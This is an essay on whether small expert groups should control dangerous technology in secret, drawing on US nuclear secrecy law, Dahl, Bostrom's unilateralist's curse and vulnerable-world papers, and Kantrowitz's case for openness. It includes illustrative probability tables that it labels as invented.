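# Should a small elite control transformative technology? Error, secrecy and unaccountable power

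## What would it mean to leave a powerful technology to a few?

Transformative technology is technology powerful enough to change whole societies, for good or ill. Some people think that a technology able to cause catastrophe is safer if a few people who understand it control it, in secret if necessary. Others reply that secrecy hides those people's mistakes and prevents anyone from holding them accountable.

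Nuclear weapons are the longest-running example. The Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that few people, even near the top of government, knew its purpose until a bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Congress then had to decide, in peacetime and in public, who should control the technology. The law it passed in 1946 still shapes US practice. Similar disputes have since arisen over cryptography, dangerous biology and advanced AI.

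Elite-only control, the position in dispute, means that a small group whose power comes from knowledge or office decides how people build and use a technology, and others have no say. This is a strong position, and many people who respect experts do not hold it. A government that takes expert advice and answers to voters does not practise elite-only control, nor does a company whose engineers design a machine that an outside inspector can ban.

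### Deciding, holding and knowing

People who argue about elite control tend to conflate authority, access and secrecy. Authority is the power to decide what people build and what they do with it. Access is having the technology itself. Secrecy is deliberately keeping information from people outside an approved group. The three often occur together, but not always.

President Truman's administration feared that military officers might use US nuclear bombs too soon, so it left nearly all of them with a civilian agency. From the Eisenhower administration onward the armed forces held almost every weapon, but they could not use one without the president's direct or delegated authority. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, on the document site The President and the Bomb, describes this as the difference between custody and use. A bomber crew can have access to a weapon that it has no right to drop.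 That authority belongs to the president, who keeps no bombs, and this is publicly known.

Knowledge of a technology can spread while access to it stays narrow. In August 1945 the Manhattan Project released a book-length account of its work, the Smyth Report, after General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and several leading scientists had checked that it would not help anyone build a bomb. *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*, from the Department of Energy, quotes the report's preface, in which the physicist Henry Smyth wrote that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens". Readers learned the basic story, but they still had no access to plutonium.

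People can keep a technology secret without official power. Early in 1940 some physicists in the United States, Leo Szilard perhaps the first of them, began to withhold papers on nuclear fission for fear of helping Nazi Germany. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy rules, the federal committee on uranium had no interest in controlling the information. An admiral who attended its April meeting suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. The scientists could keep their work secret, but they had no authority over what any government might do with it.

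A recent case from AI mostly concerns access. In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order encouraging developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order gives more people early access, but it also adds some secrecy by telling agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI. Neither measure gives anyone the power to stop a release, so the developer still makes that decision.

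A sound argument for restricting knowledge of a technology is not enough to justify restricting who has a say in how it is used. Even if bomb designs ought to stay secret, it does not follow that the people who know them should pick the targets. Likewise, even if the public should have the last word on nuclear policy, it does not follow that the public should have plutonium.

### Error, abuse and accountability

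An error is a decision or design that fails to serve the controllers' own aims, such as a bomb design that allows an accidental explosion. Abuse is the use of control to benefit the controllers or harm others in ways the controllers could not defend in public. Controllers regret their errors, but they may be quite content with abuse that succeeds.

For this reason, the same arrangement can reduce error while increasing abuse. Suppose a mixed board of local politicians hands a dangerous reactor over to five excellent engineers, who meet in private and keep the records. The engineers know more than the politicians did, and having fewer people at the controls leaves fewer chances for a mistake. Now suppose they find it cheaper to let waste into the river and mark the measurements secret. Their skill doesn't prevent this and, if anything, helps them do it well. The secrecy that protected the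 reactor from saboteurs also keeps out the neighbours who would have objected. Bringing back the old board might stop the dumping but also lead to more mistakes.

Leaving a technology to a few might not even reduce errors. Quist lists wrong decisions among the downsides of classification, since they follow when clearance rules keep relevant facts from the people deciding.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can find out the facts and impose consequences. Quist gives an example of each of these two powers failing. In the 1960 presidential election, the challenger accused the party in office of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had gathered evidence against this "missile gap", but the incumbent party's candidate could not reveal it and lost very narrowly. Voters could impose consequences but lacked the facts,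 though in this case the secrecy may have hurt the people keeping it. In the Iran-Contra arms scandal, prosecutors had the facts about Oliver North, a former White House aide, but in 1988 and 1989 they dropped some charges against him because proving them in open court required classified documents.

The standard reply from insiders, which Quist also records, is that anyone who knew what they know would agree with them. That may be true, but outsiders have no way to check, and a judgment that nobody else can check is not accountable, even when it is right.

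### Bacon's House of inventors

The idea that scientists should govern their own discoveries is much older than the atomic bomb. In *The New Atlantis*, an unfinished fable published in 1627, the year after his death, Francis Bacon imagines an island called Bensalem with a great research college, Salomon's House. Twelve of its 36 fellows sail abroad, posing as people from other countries, and bring back books and reports of experiments. The rest collect, try and interpret experiments at home. The college produces medicines, new plants, boats that go under water, and guns more powerful than Europe's greatest cannons.

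One of the fathers of the House explains that the fellows consult about which inventions to publish, and all swear to conceal those they "think fit to keep secret". He adds, in the Project Gutenberg text, that "some of those we do reveal sometimes to the state and some not". The fellows therefore control what happens to the inventions they hold, and keep some secret from their own government as well as from the public.

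Benjamin Farrington's lecture *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon* reads the oath as a promise to withhold what might be harmful, even from the State if necessary. This reading is generous, because the father mentions no test of harm, only what the fellows think fit. He also mentions nobody to whom an islander could appeal. The House does forbid one kind of abuse, punishing fellows with disgrace and fines for presenting a natural effect as a marvel, but the fellows made that rule themselves. The scheme looks attractive because Bacon takes their goodness for granted. Seventeenth-century admirers, including Samuel Hartlib's circle, tried to build something like the college in England, according to the catalogue entry *New Atlantis* from the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

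### How the United States took control of the bomb

The American arrangement began with scientists too. In 1940 a council of leading civilian researchers, whose job was to bring new science to the military, adopted the rule that people would receive only the classified information their own task required. The rule helped persuade sceptical officers that academics could keep secrets. Groves then enforced it across the Manhattan Project as "need to know".

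After the war, the War Department sponsored a bill that would have let a new commission write its own secrecy regulations. Many of the project's scientists fought it, arguing that there was "no secret" to the atomic bomb because the discoveries behind it were in print and any well-funded laboratory could find out the rest. (The physicist Hans Bethe agreed about the atomic bomb, but said of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb that followed, "this time we have a real secret to protect" (Secrecy News, 2021).) The scientists helped kill the bill. Senator Brien McMahon offered another, whose first draft left the underlying science open and allowed secrecy only for specific applications.

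The historian Alex Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, describes how Groves leaked news of a minor Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946 and, in the alarm that followed, McMahon's committee replaced the bill's section on the "dissemination of information" with one on its "control".

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Nine civilian advisers counselled it on technical matters, and a committee of officers could take military objections up to the president. The president decided each year how much bomb material to produce and could direct the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent,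 which it had to obtain at least once a year. The experts therefore advised and managed under an elected politician. The Act does not specify who may order the use of a weapon; the president's power to do that rests on other grounds.

The Act gave the Commission almost complete control over access to fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. The Commission owned all of it in the country, along with every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Researchers and doctors could borrow some of the material, but never enough for a weapon.

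Congress created a new legal category of secret information called Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material or using it for power. Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be. Restricted Data is nicknamed "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, until the government removes it from the category. The design had a surprisingly liberal purpose. Congress defined the category as broadly as it could so that the Commission, in McMahon's words, "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the crime".

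Until 1969 a person who disclosed Restricted Data to injure the United States could be executed. The doctrine also applies to people who have never worked for the government, so an inventor could in principle produce Restricted Data and not be allowed to possess it. In 1950 *Scientific American* had already printed 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article by Bethe on the hydrogen bomb when the Commission asked for cuts. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed the copies, according to Quist. The courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows all this. The government has tested the doctrine in court only once, in 1979, and that case ended before the appeal judges ruled.

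To see Restricted Data lawfully, a person needs a clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The 1946 Act required the FBI to investigate each candidate's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the Commission decided. A 1954 revision, which aimed to open nuclear power to industry, led to a limited "L" clearance alongside the full "Q" clearance. A cleared person must also have a need to know. Under the official definition in NIST's glossary entry *need-to-know*, someone in the executive branch must determine that the recipient requires specific information for a lawful government function.

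Requiring a security clearance does not by itself keep the group small. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reported an official total of 4.9 million people, though that figure covers secrets of every kind, not just nuclear ones. Most of them make no important decisions about the technologies they read about. The officials who oversee the vetting also lack a clear view of it. More than 100 agencies now take part, and GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 63 percent of the 305 statistics it checked, which officials use to supervise the process at seven agencies, were inaccurate or incomplete.

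The Act put the Commission under the oversight of Congress and the courts. It created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members of either group could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" and report to Congress every January and July, and the courts could review its actions. On paper, this was milder than elite-only control, though how well the committee oversaw the Commission is disputed.

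The president may not have full control over every official secret. Most secrets rest on executive orders, and *The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) notes that some interpreters give the president complete power over them. But Restricted Data, which covers nuclear secrets, rests on a statute. The Department of Energy, as the Commission's successor, starts the process of declassifying it, and the president's only explicit role is to break a tie between Energy and Defense. Wellerstein therefore thinks it unlikely that a president, who can order a nuclear strike, can also declassify nuclear secrets at will, though no court has ruled on the point.

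### Safer than what?

To call elite control safer is to call it safer than something, and the verdict depends a great deal on what the something is.

One alternative is open publication, which lets everyone know how a technology works, though access to the materials may still be restricted. Another is to have many independent holders who each make their own decisions about the technology. They can expose and restrain one another, but any one of them can start a disaster. A third is for the same small group to keep the technology and make the decisions, while outside reviewers read its files, question its members and, if necessary, stop the work.

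Elite control might do well against one of these alternatives and badly against another, so it is tempting to pick the easiest comparison. A defender of the 1946 Act who compares it with letting anyone have plutonium will win easily but show nothing about McMahon's first draft, which had a civilian commission and very little secrecy. A critic wins just as easily by comparing the real Commission with a calm and fully informed public. For the bomb, the hardest comparison for defenders of elite-only control is with the same few people guarding the same plutonium under reviewers who have the power to find out what they are doing and stop them.

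## Why might a small, informed group be safer?

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. His remedy is for philosophers to become kings or for kings to take up philosophy. The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by a minority considered better qualified than the public "guardianship". In his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he asked whether the bomb had strengthened the case for it. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from the book, Dahl (1985) found the same idea in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the party as a vanguard. He refused to dismiss guardianship just because brutal governments had used it as an excuse, since they had used democratic ideas that way too.

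Dahl had worried about the problem for decades. In a 1953 essay, he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

### The case for guardians

Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument for guardianship has four premises:

- A mistake could kill millions of people.
- Most citizens know too little to make the decisions well.
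- Some people do know enough.
- A country can identify those people and trust them.

If all four are true, it seems reckless to let anyone else decide.

Dahl accepted that the stakes are extreme. He used nuclear weapons as his example because he thought hardly any other policy gave better support to guardianship, or rule by a specially qualified minority. But he denied that high stakes favour guardians. He argued that a country that wants above all to avoid the worst outcome should ask how badly each system can fail, and that undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century. Most of those leaders were dictators who ran whole countries, so their record is weaker evidence about an expert agency inside a democracy.

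Dahl also accepted that most citizens lack the specialised knowledge to make technical decisions. The usual answer is that voters can delegate these decisions to experts. Dahl replied, in a passage from the book that Foreign Policy In Focus quotes, that people can delegate safely only if they understand the terms. Otherwise they have "alienated" their authority, or given it away, and the country has a regime of guardianship even though it keeps its democratic forms. He thought Americans had already done this with the bomb, leaving to "a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance to ourselves and mankind".

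Public ignorance alarmed Dahl, but he did not think it justified rule by guardians. He argued that citizens who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes, and that guardianship would deprive them of the practice. This argument is hard to apply to nuclear war, where the first mistake could leave no chance to learn. But secrecy laws cause some of the public's ignorance, so that ignorance is a poor reason to keep those laws.

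Dahl's main objection is to the premise that some people know enough. A decision about nuclear weapons requires technical knowledge of what the weapons do and how an enemy might respond. It also requires moral judgment about whether a country may threaten a war that it would be wrong to fight, which targets it may hit, and when surrender is better than fighting on. American Catholic bishops argued in a 1983 pastoral letter that it would be wrong for a country to strike back at enemy cities even after losing its own. People can disagree with the bishops, but a physicist has no special standing to correct them. Dahl suspected that years of specialised work might dull an expert's moral sense.

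A defender of guardians might suggest that experts estimate the risks and apply whatever moral rule everyone agrees on. Dahl answered that judgments about risk mix technical and moral knowledge too thoroughly for that. In an example he borrowed from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so both save 200 on average. Most people choose the first, but when the experimenters reworded the same options, most chose the second. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

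He then imagined two nuclear strategies. One offers a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills almost everyone in the United States. The other makes war more likely, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first strategy carries a 10% chance of a war that kills everyone and the second a 40% chance of a war that kills a quarter. The expected death toll is 10% of the population in both cases. Intelligence analysts might help estimate the probabilities of war, though even these estimates would be largely guesses. Their training doesn't equip them to judge whether a country should accept four times the risk of war so that most of its people would survive one.

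Dahl did not fully trust the experts' technical judgment either. He cited US planners' decision to fit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Critics, relying on common sense about how rivals behave, warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. This is only one case, though, and Dahl picked it with hindsight.

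A country can use experts' knowledge without leaving the moral judgments to them, by having experts supply the estimates while people who answer to the public choose between the gambles. There is a good case for leaving both tasks to experts if they are no worse than other people at moral judgment and much better on the facts. But the country would lose something if the experts' values or interests differed from everyone else's, and dividing the tasks avoids that risk. Dahl's objection is a good argument for this division, though it does not establish that the public would choose well.

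Dahl doubted that guardians could be trusted with power. He cited Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they can protect themselves. He also argued that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify guardians, train them, or remove the ones who turn out badly. In Plato's allegory of the cave, the philosopher who has left the cave and seen the sun does not want to go back down and govern, so the people who seek power are unlikely to be the ones Plato had in mind.

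These objections are strongest against guardians whom nobody can remove. At least on paper, the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946 was removable, because the president could dismiss its members for cause and Congress could rewrite the law. Dahl still thought the public's control over nuclear policy was mostly nominal. Van Buuren is more pessimistic in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, arguing that a country can make its nuclear policy more or less compatible with democracy by changing its ideas about strategy, but never compatible enough.

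### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for small numbers is that fewer people could make a disastrous mistake, even if they are no wiser than anyone else. Suppose n well-meaning people can each carry out a disastrous act alone, and each has a small probability p of wrongly judging it worthwhile. Each person then holds back with probability 1 − p. If their judgments are independent, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

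If each actor independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of disaster is 4.9% with five actors, passes one half at 69, and reaches 63.4% with 100. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect and compared it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released rabbits, and it took only one who thought a few could do little harm.

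In a model of the unilateralist's curse, each actor sees the true value of an act plus a random error, and goes ahead if the total looks positive. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half. The curse is weaker for acts that are plainly terrible. At a true value of −3, the chance is 0.7% with five actors and 13% with 100.

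Real actors seldom judge independently, because they read the same reports and trained in the same places. Suppose that half the time they all rely on a single shared judgment, such as the conclusion of one briefing, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The rest of the time they judge independently, as before. The table gives the chance of disaster when any one of them can act alone and when all of them must agree.

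| Actors | Anyone can act, independent | Anyone can act, half shared | All must agree, independent | All must agree, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 0.00000001% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 32.2% | almost 0 | 0.5% |

When many people can each act alone, shared judgment makes them less dangerous as a group because they tend to be right or wrong together. If they always shared one judgment, 100 actors would be no riskier than one. But shared judgment also removes most of the benefit of giving each member of a group a veto. Five independent people who must all agree will almost never approve a disaster, while five who depend on the same briefing half the time are only twice as safe as one person alone. A committee of insiders with similar careers and the same files is much closer to the second case.

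Vetoes can also block good proposals. If each of five people has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, at least one of them will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and their examples include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes that well-meaning people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. One way is to demand stronger evidence. In a version of the model where good and bad acts are equally common, a member of a pair should act only if they estimate the act's value at more than 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. People could also vote or defer to existing laws. Even letting only the tallest person decide does nearly as well in the five-person model as calculating the right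 threshold. This rule works because it cuts the number of people who can act from five to one, regardless of how wise that person is. The curse therefore doesn't support Plato's claim that the one who decides should be a philosopher.

It also doesn't give much support to secrecy. Keeping a method secret reduces the number of possible actors when knowing the method is enough to use it. If the act also requires plutonium, only people with plutonium can act, however many others know the method. Secrecy can also hinder the most obvious remedy, which is for the actors to compare their evidence before anyone acts. The exception is when sharing the evidence is itself the dangerous act.

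Everyone in the model wants the common good, so it covers error but not abuse. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses. Outsiders are better off if any one boss can wreck the cartel by walking out. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, raises a similar problem. Most people with access presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

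The three philosophers suggest that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. But outsiders cannot judge a secret without hearing it. The draft suggests that insiders could imagine what outsiders would want if they knew the secret. The insiders would then be speaking for the people they are keeping the secret from, and nobody could check their answer.

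It is also unclear how often the curse matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but points out that societies often catch one person's mistake later. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because it still faces years of testing. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Transformative technology may well involve all three.

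### Dangerous knowledge and a vulnerable world

The case for secrecy needs a different premise, that true information can do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is an example. Sometimes a general idea is enough. Once a capable team knows that a fission bomb is possible, for instance, it can work out the details. Discussing facts already in print can also be risky, if an attacker learns from the discussion which of a thousand published methods to try.

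Bostrom thinks the best response to hazardous information is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. Clumsy suppression also attracts attention. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, the book became a bestseller. A government can reduce some hazards without keeping any secrets, by funding less of the research that would produce dangerous knowledge. Since scholars tend to favour their own fields, one approach he describes would bring in outsiders and give democratic processes more influence over what scientists study, whereas the fellows of Bacon's House settled such matters among themselves.

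In a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have had to either warn other physicists without telling them why or spread the secret by explaining it. Sooner or later somebody would have published or rediscovered it. After that, several hundred people, each willing to destroy a different city, might have been enough to ruin civilisation. Bostrom considers it lucky that real bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

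Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

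If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, Nick Bostrom argues, secrecy will not be enough. Censorship is "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can make the same discovery. Limiting access helps with some threats. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. But a general solution would require far stronger policing within states and an authority above them. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

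Bostrom leaves open whether, on balance, the world should build this. He admits that a world government could become a single point of failure, since a bad ideology might capture it permanently. Most of his argument concerns acts that nearly everyone wants to prevent, such as blowing up a city, and a power to stop those acts need not include a power to settle disputed policy questions. However, he also says that a single dominant superpower able to impose a solution would be enough to deal with this one danger. The hypothesis by itself would therefore permit elite-only control on a world scale, and any objection to such control must rest on other grounds.

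In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit in California, follow the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that we should ask whether there has to be a single ruler at all, rather than who should rule. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers, as they see it, cared more about avoiding tyranny than about building an ideal government. For dangerous technology, they favour automated monitors that watch one another, run on openly published designs, and reveal what they have recorded only when someone crosses a line that everybody agreed on in advance. They want the same kind of balance for AI that exceeds human intelligence, with many systems serving different people and none able to take over.

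This plan seems to multiply the number of actors, but whether the curse counts against it depends on what each actor can do alone. If the monitors can act only when many of them agree, the plan works like a shared veto. If any one of many AI systems could cause a catastrophe, spreading them widely increases the danger.

Peterson and colleagues concede that preventing biological attacks would take roughly as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. They also have no simple answer to the danger of building such a defence. The first country to finish one might attack its rivals, and the rivals, expecting this, might attack before the defence was ready. So the two sides disagree less about how much monitoring may be needed than about whether one authority should do it and whether outsiders may inspect the system.

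### May the arrangement itself be secret?

A country can keep a bomb design secret while publishing the law on who guards it. Some philosophers have defended a deeper secrecy that also hides the principles people act on. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who judged acts by their effects on everyone's happiness, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. If the act were done openly, other people might copy it where it would do harm, or lose faith in a useful rule. He concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". He thought this paradox would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians.

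Nuclear deterrence provides a strong case for the view that a small, informed group might be safer. Suppose that a president agrees with the Catholic bishops that it would be wrong to destroy an enemy's cities in revenge. Announcing this might invite an attack. If so, the best thing the president can do for everyone, including the enemy's citizens, is to privately resolve never to retaliate and let the world believe that he would.

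Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argued that if consequences determine what is right, and publicity changes the consequences, then an act can sometimes be right only if it is done in secret. They thought this also helps explain why people disapprove of some acts that consequentialism recommends.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), required the principles that govern a society's main institutions to be public. Everyone must be able to know what they are and that others accept them too. This publicity condition allows some secrets. Citizens could openly agree to a law that hides bomb designs, like the one Congress passed in 1946, but officials could not govern by a rule that they would have to hide from citizens. Bernard Williams attacked Sidgwick's position as "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences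 of British colonial governors. He had in mind an elite that manages other people by a theory it does not share with them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have the stronger argument about single acts, and the president in the example seems right to keep quiet. But their conclusion is about which acts are right, and a country designing an institution must also consider what officials will do when they are wrong about that. An official who may act on hidden principles has to judge both that the act is justified and that nobody will find out, and other people can't correct either judgment until it is too late. Citizens also can't take back a power they don't know anyone has, so Dahl's worry about alienated authority is most serious here.

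## How can secrecy itself cause mistakes?

Hiding a plan from enemies also hides it from people who might have seen what was wrong with it. For this reason, Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who had helped work out how missile warheads could re-enter the atmosphere without burning up, thought that a country weakens its own defences by keeping too many secrets. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), an essay for the Foresight Institute, defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions.

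Kantrowitz took the title of "The Weapon of Openness" from a remark by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that "the best weapon of a democracy should be the weapon of openness". Openness also helps a country's rivals, so the claim is that a democracy gains more from it than they do. Kantrowitz applied this only to military technology during a long peacetime rivalry, and he did not object to hiding the positions of submarines.

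### From lost critics to cherished errors

Kantrowitz followed Karl Popper in describing progress as trial and the elimination of error. Trial requires somebody to listen to an unexpected idea. Hierarchies are bad at listening to such ideas, so an inventor usually has to persuade people outside the organisation first, which secrecy makes much harder. Secrecy also excludes outside scientists who would have looked for the project's faults. Kantrowitz expected these losses to matter most for large advances, since a small improvement needs little new knowledge and may need only a good plan.

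Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors from cherished ones. People can correct an ordinary error, such as a wrong figure in a table, without embarrassing anyone powerful. A cherished error is one that powerful people have reasons of prestige, politics or money to protect. For instance, a director who has promised Congress a particular design may not want to hear that it fails. In open science, critics attack such errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, Kantrowitz argued, a dispute over such an error almost inevitably becomes political, and the side with more power wins, even though everyone still argues in scientific terms.

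Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The leaders of such a programme need allies, and a technical choice may decide whether money goes to Ohio or Texas. Outside critics could have pushed for decisions based on technical merit, but the government classified most work on countermeasures, the methods an enemy might use to get missiles through. Public debate became a contest between eminent people interpreting secret facts, and he complained that nobody could tell "whether politics or science is speaking".

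Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy does more damage over time. In 1982 Reagan had signed an order forbidding officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes. Kantrowitz remarked that this orders criminals not to conceal their crimes, and he read the list of forbidden purposes as a guide to what secrecy is good for. He thought that people see colleagues abuse secrecy, get ahead and escape punishment, so they copy them, and the rule becomes harder to enforce. Because this takes years, a new organisation that recruits people in an emergency may keep their good habits for a while, which is how Kantrowitz explained the success of secret science in the Second World War. He was convinced that things would have gone quite differently if the United States had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

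His remedy was to pay for open research as well as secret research. The government would hide the design of its decoy warheads, while academics with no access to secrets studied the general science of telling decoys from real warheads. He had some reason to think public argument could work. In 1985 four scientists, including a leading critic of missile defence, cross-examined one another at Dartmouth College and found they agreed on a surprising number of technical points, according to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*.

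The essay has little other evidence. Kantrowitz pointed out that technology advanced fastest in the open societies of western Europe and America, but those countries differed from others in many ways besides openness. He admitted that scientists are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. He also told Reason that he needed to learn more of the history of secrecy to make his case properly.

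### More insiders or a few outsiders?

A secret project loses its outside critics, which leaves fewer people to catch its errors. If each reviewer of a design has a 30% chance of catching a given error, independently of the others, the error gets past n reviewers with probability 0.7^n, which is 34% for three reviewers and 0.08% for twenty. On these assumptions, a secret project could apparently make up for the missing outsiders by giving more people clearance to review the design.

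But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose 10% of errors are invisible to everyone with the insiders' training, and each insider still has a 30% chance of catching any other error. The chance that an error survives n insiders is now 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7^n, which never falls below 10% however large n is. The last column of the table adds five outsiders. Each also has a 30% chance of catching any error, including those the insiders can't see, because the outsiders' training is different.

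| Insiders | Survival if no error is invisible | Survival if 10% are invisible to insiders | The same, with five outsiders added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 73% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 34% | 41% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

Three insiders and five outsiders catch more errors than twenty insiders alone. The outsiders needn't be very good. If ten outsiders who each catch only 15% of errors joined the twenty insiders, only 2.0% of errors would survive. These numbers are invented, and real outsiders may share some of the insiders' blind spots.

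The model also assumes that somebody fixes every error a reviewer catches. If nobody will fix a fifth of the errors because people are attached to them, at least 20% survive no matter who reviews the design. Outsiders can help with those only if they can force a correction, for example by making the problem public.

### Compartments and clearances

The need-to-know rule keeps even most insiders from seeing a whole project. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) call this internal secrecy and describe agencies that discourage staff from sharing information with colleagues, overseers or even their own superiors. Agencies have good reason to do this, since a spy or leaker can reveal only what they know.

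When a secret project is divided into compartments, nobody may be able to put the facts together. Suppose a project has 100 important facts, split evenly among ten compartments, and someone must know two particular facts to see a danger. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs lie inside a single compartment. If every pair is equally likely to be the dangerous one, there is a 9% chance that both facts are in the same compartment, where someone could notice the danger. If the danger depends on three facts, the chance is 0.7%. A supervisor with access to all ten compartments could see everything in principle, but would have to think of the right combination with little help from the people who understand the parts.

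Compartments are also hard to undo. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, a commission urged US intelligence agencies to collaborate more. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a "frantic" effort to redesign how the agencies were held to account, and call accountability "more mantra than panacea".

Clearances may also change how people listen. In late 1968, as Henry Kissinger prepared to enter government, Daniel Ellsberg, then a respected analyst of the Vietnam War, warned him about the clearances above top secret he was about to receive, perhaps fifteen or twenty of them. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the warning from Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about policy for years without the secret information. After about two weeks he would forget that feeling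 and think everyone without the clearances was a fool. He would need two or three years to learn that the secret information was often wrong and left out a great deal.

In *Secrets*, Ellsberg says that people with access to secret information find it very hard to learn from anyone without it. When they listen to an expert who has no clearances, they ask themselves, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" They find this exercise so torturous that they give it up and stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they begin to treat the expert as someone to manipulate. Ellsberg compares the information to the potion with which Circe turned shipwrecked sailors into swine, who could no longer speak or help one another find the way home.

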